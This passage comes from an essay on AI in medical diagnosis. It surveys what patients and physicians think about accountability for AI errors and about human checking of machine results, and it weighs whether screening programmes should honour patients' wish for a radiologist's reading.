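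The second pair of figures adds up to more than 100%, so people could evidently approve of both arrangements. The mammography survey seems to have counted only the arrangement each person preferred. Someone who would accept a machine's diagnosis but prefers a physician's could therefore count as a supporter in one survey and an opponent in the other. This may explain much of the gap between 4% and 41%, although people may also feel differently about moles and mammograms.

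These percentages don't show whether people would change their answers if they knew the system's accuracy or if a physician's reading meant waiting another two months. The focus groups suggest that both matter. Karger's participants cared about faster reading only if it led to earlier appointments, earlier diagnosis or more time with the physician. They didn't want a practice to use the time saved to see more patients.

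People's choices when they need a test may differ from their answers in opinion surveys. In the American trial of diabetic eye screening, young people were far more likely to have an autonomous examination at their clinic than to visit the specialist they were referred to. These families had agreed to take part in a trial, so they were probably more open to the technology than most. A same-day test is also more convenient than another appointment, a factor that opinion surveys can easily leave out.

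### Wanting someone who can answer for it

Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, surveyed 51 men treated for prostate cancer in Liège, Belgium. About 71% agreed that AI could improve diagnosis, but only 45% wanted it in their own care. Another 45% were uncertain, and 10% refused. Of the 28 men who were uncertain or unwilling, about half were highly concerned about losing human contact, and nearly as many were highly concerned about who would be accountable for errors.

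In later interviews and focus groups, 16 patients insisted that a physician remain responsible. They also forgave physicians' errors more readily than a machine's. Koshmanova and colleagues attribute this partly to physicians being identifiable people who can explain what happened.

A patient can want this explanation without wanting a second reading of every image. A medical director who had promised to answer for the system's errors could give it, even if she never saw the image. The Liège study doesn't show whether that would satisfy patients, because it described AI working alongside physicians and didn't cover AI working alone. Some of the patients weren't interested in whether their doctor used AI, and one compared it to a plumber's tools.

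### What physicians accept

Physicians mostly agree that they should be responsible for the diagnosis. For *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026) interviewed 12 physicians in Stockholm about software that interprets heart tracings. One said that the output should arrive like a laboratory result and count only after a physician had assessed it alongside the patient's other information and signed it. In this physician's view, whoever signed it would be responsible if the diagnosis was wrong.

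Physicians who treated the software like a laboratory would do less than Karger's patients ask of them, since physicians don't repeat laboratory measurements. None of the 12 had used the newer software, though all knew an older program that interprets tracings automatically. Allgårdh and colleagues warn that the software may add to physicians' work if they must repeatedly verify and document uncertain outputs.

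Respondents in larger surveys were more willing to divide the blame. Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, asked 498 German physicians, most of them radiologists, who should be responsible for wrong diagnoses involving AI. They could name several parties, and 62.7% named physicians, 57.2% manufacturers and 36.7% hospitals. In a survey by the European Society of Radiology that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

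Such percentages vary a lot between groups. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four surveys in which the share of respondents worried about accountability for misdiagnosis ranged from 12% to 85%. The German survey dates from 2021 and early 2022, before most physicians had tried a language model.

Physicians who accept responsibility may still resent it. The 11 physicians whom Koshmanova and colleagues interviewed said that they remained responsible, although they had no control over how the systems were designed. One radiologist, who would have preferred the developers to take responsibility, said that if physicians must supervise everything and also remain responsible, "then it's not worth the money". Another said that the software saved no time, because "we just look at the scans the same way".

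Here, people who work with the software raise the verification dilemma again. Their objection is stronger than a complaint about workload, because they would be held responsible for faults they can neither see nor correct. But like the AMA, they have a financial and professional interest in who is held liable.

Whether physicians can refuse the system's advice also affects whom people hold responsible. Huang, George and colleagues (2023), in *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?*, interviewed 30 physicians in India and 15 in Singapore about software that would recommend antibiotics. Most thought that physicians should remain liable because they make the final decision. Some would hold the hospital responsible if it made the system mandatory. The study gives a senior consultant in Singapore as an example of this view, and quotes a consultant in India who expected physicians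 to be liable whatever system they used.

The argument for blaming the hospital is sound if "mandatory" means that a physician must follow the recommendation. If she only has to consult the system and can override it, she keeps much of her control, and the hospital should answer mainly for choosing a bad system or punishing people who disagree with it. A physician also has more to go on when choosing an antibiotic than when given an all-clear, since she knows the patient's symptoms and test results.

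Some physicians doubt that they would keep checking AI output. Heinrichs and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians. One expected to rely blindly on AI and stop verifying it. Another predicted that physicians would use the time saved on each scan to read more scans, 60 instead of 50. Patients in the focus groups had similar fears.

### Should patients' expectations settle the matter?

Patients want a physician to check the machine, but experiments on automation bias suggest that the physician may miss many of its errors and overrule some of its correct results. This conflict depends partly on what "checking" means. Karger's patients asked for an independent diagnosis, which can help when the physician and the machine make different mistakes. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and the system found slightly more cancers than two radiologists. In an overworked department, a physician is likely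 to take only a quick look at the machine's finished result, and the evidence that this helps is much weaker.

One view is that medicine should do as patients ask anyway. They bear the harm of a missed cancer, they often pay for the service through taxes or insurance, and they can refuse to take part. Their ability to refuse matters even if their beliefs about checking are wrong. In PRAIM, leaving the examinations tagged as normal unread would have missed just under 1% of the cancers that screening found. If one woman in a hundred stayed at home because no radiologist would look at her images, and those women had an average risk, screening would miss slightly more cancers than that. The loss of trust that worries Kristina Lång could therefore also lead to missed cancers.

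On the other view, people want universal checking because they overestimate what it achieves, and hospitals should correct that mistake instead of designing a service to fit it. The mock-jury experiments offer some support, since a few figures about errors changed people's judgements. Many patients also have little experience on which to base a view. In Liège, nearly a quarter didn't know whether AI had been used in their own diagnosis.

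But hospitals would have to give people the right figures. A woman who learns that Google's system missed nearly half of the cancers in the British test might well demand a radiologist. She also needs to know that the first human readers missed more than half, and how well people and machines did together. If she still wants a radiologist then, it is hard to call her preference a mistake.

The second view is more convincing about accuracy, which researchers can measure, than about the other things patients want. A physician who knows the patient's history may notice something that an image-reading system can't, and error rates are not evidence that a patient is wrong to want an explanation from a person. European product law makes a similar distinction by judging products on the safety people are *entitled* to expect, which may be more or less than they do expect.

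A screening programme could respect both views by telling women how it reads their images and letting those who want a radiologist ask for one. The patients in Karger's study considered this choice important. The programme would also learn from women's choices how much they value a human reading. It would keep most of the time it saved if few women asked, but if most did, it would have to hire the radiologists or explain why it couldn't.
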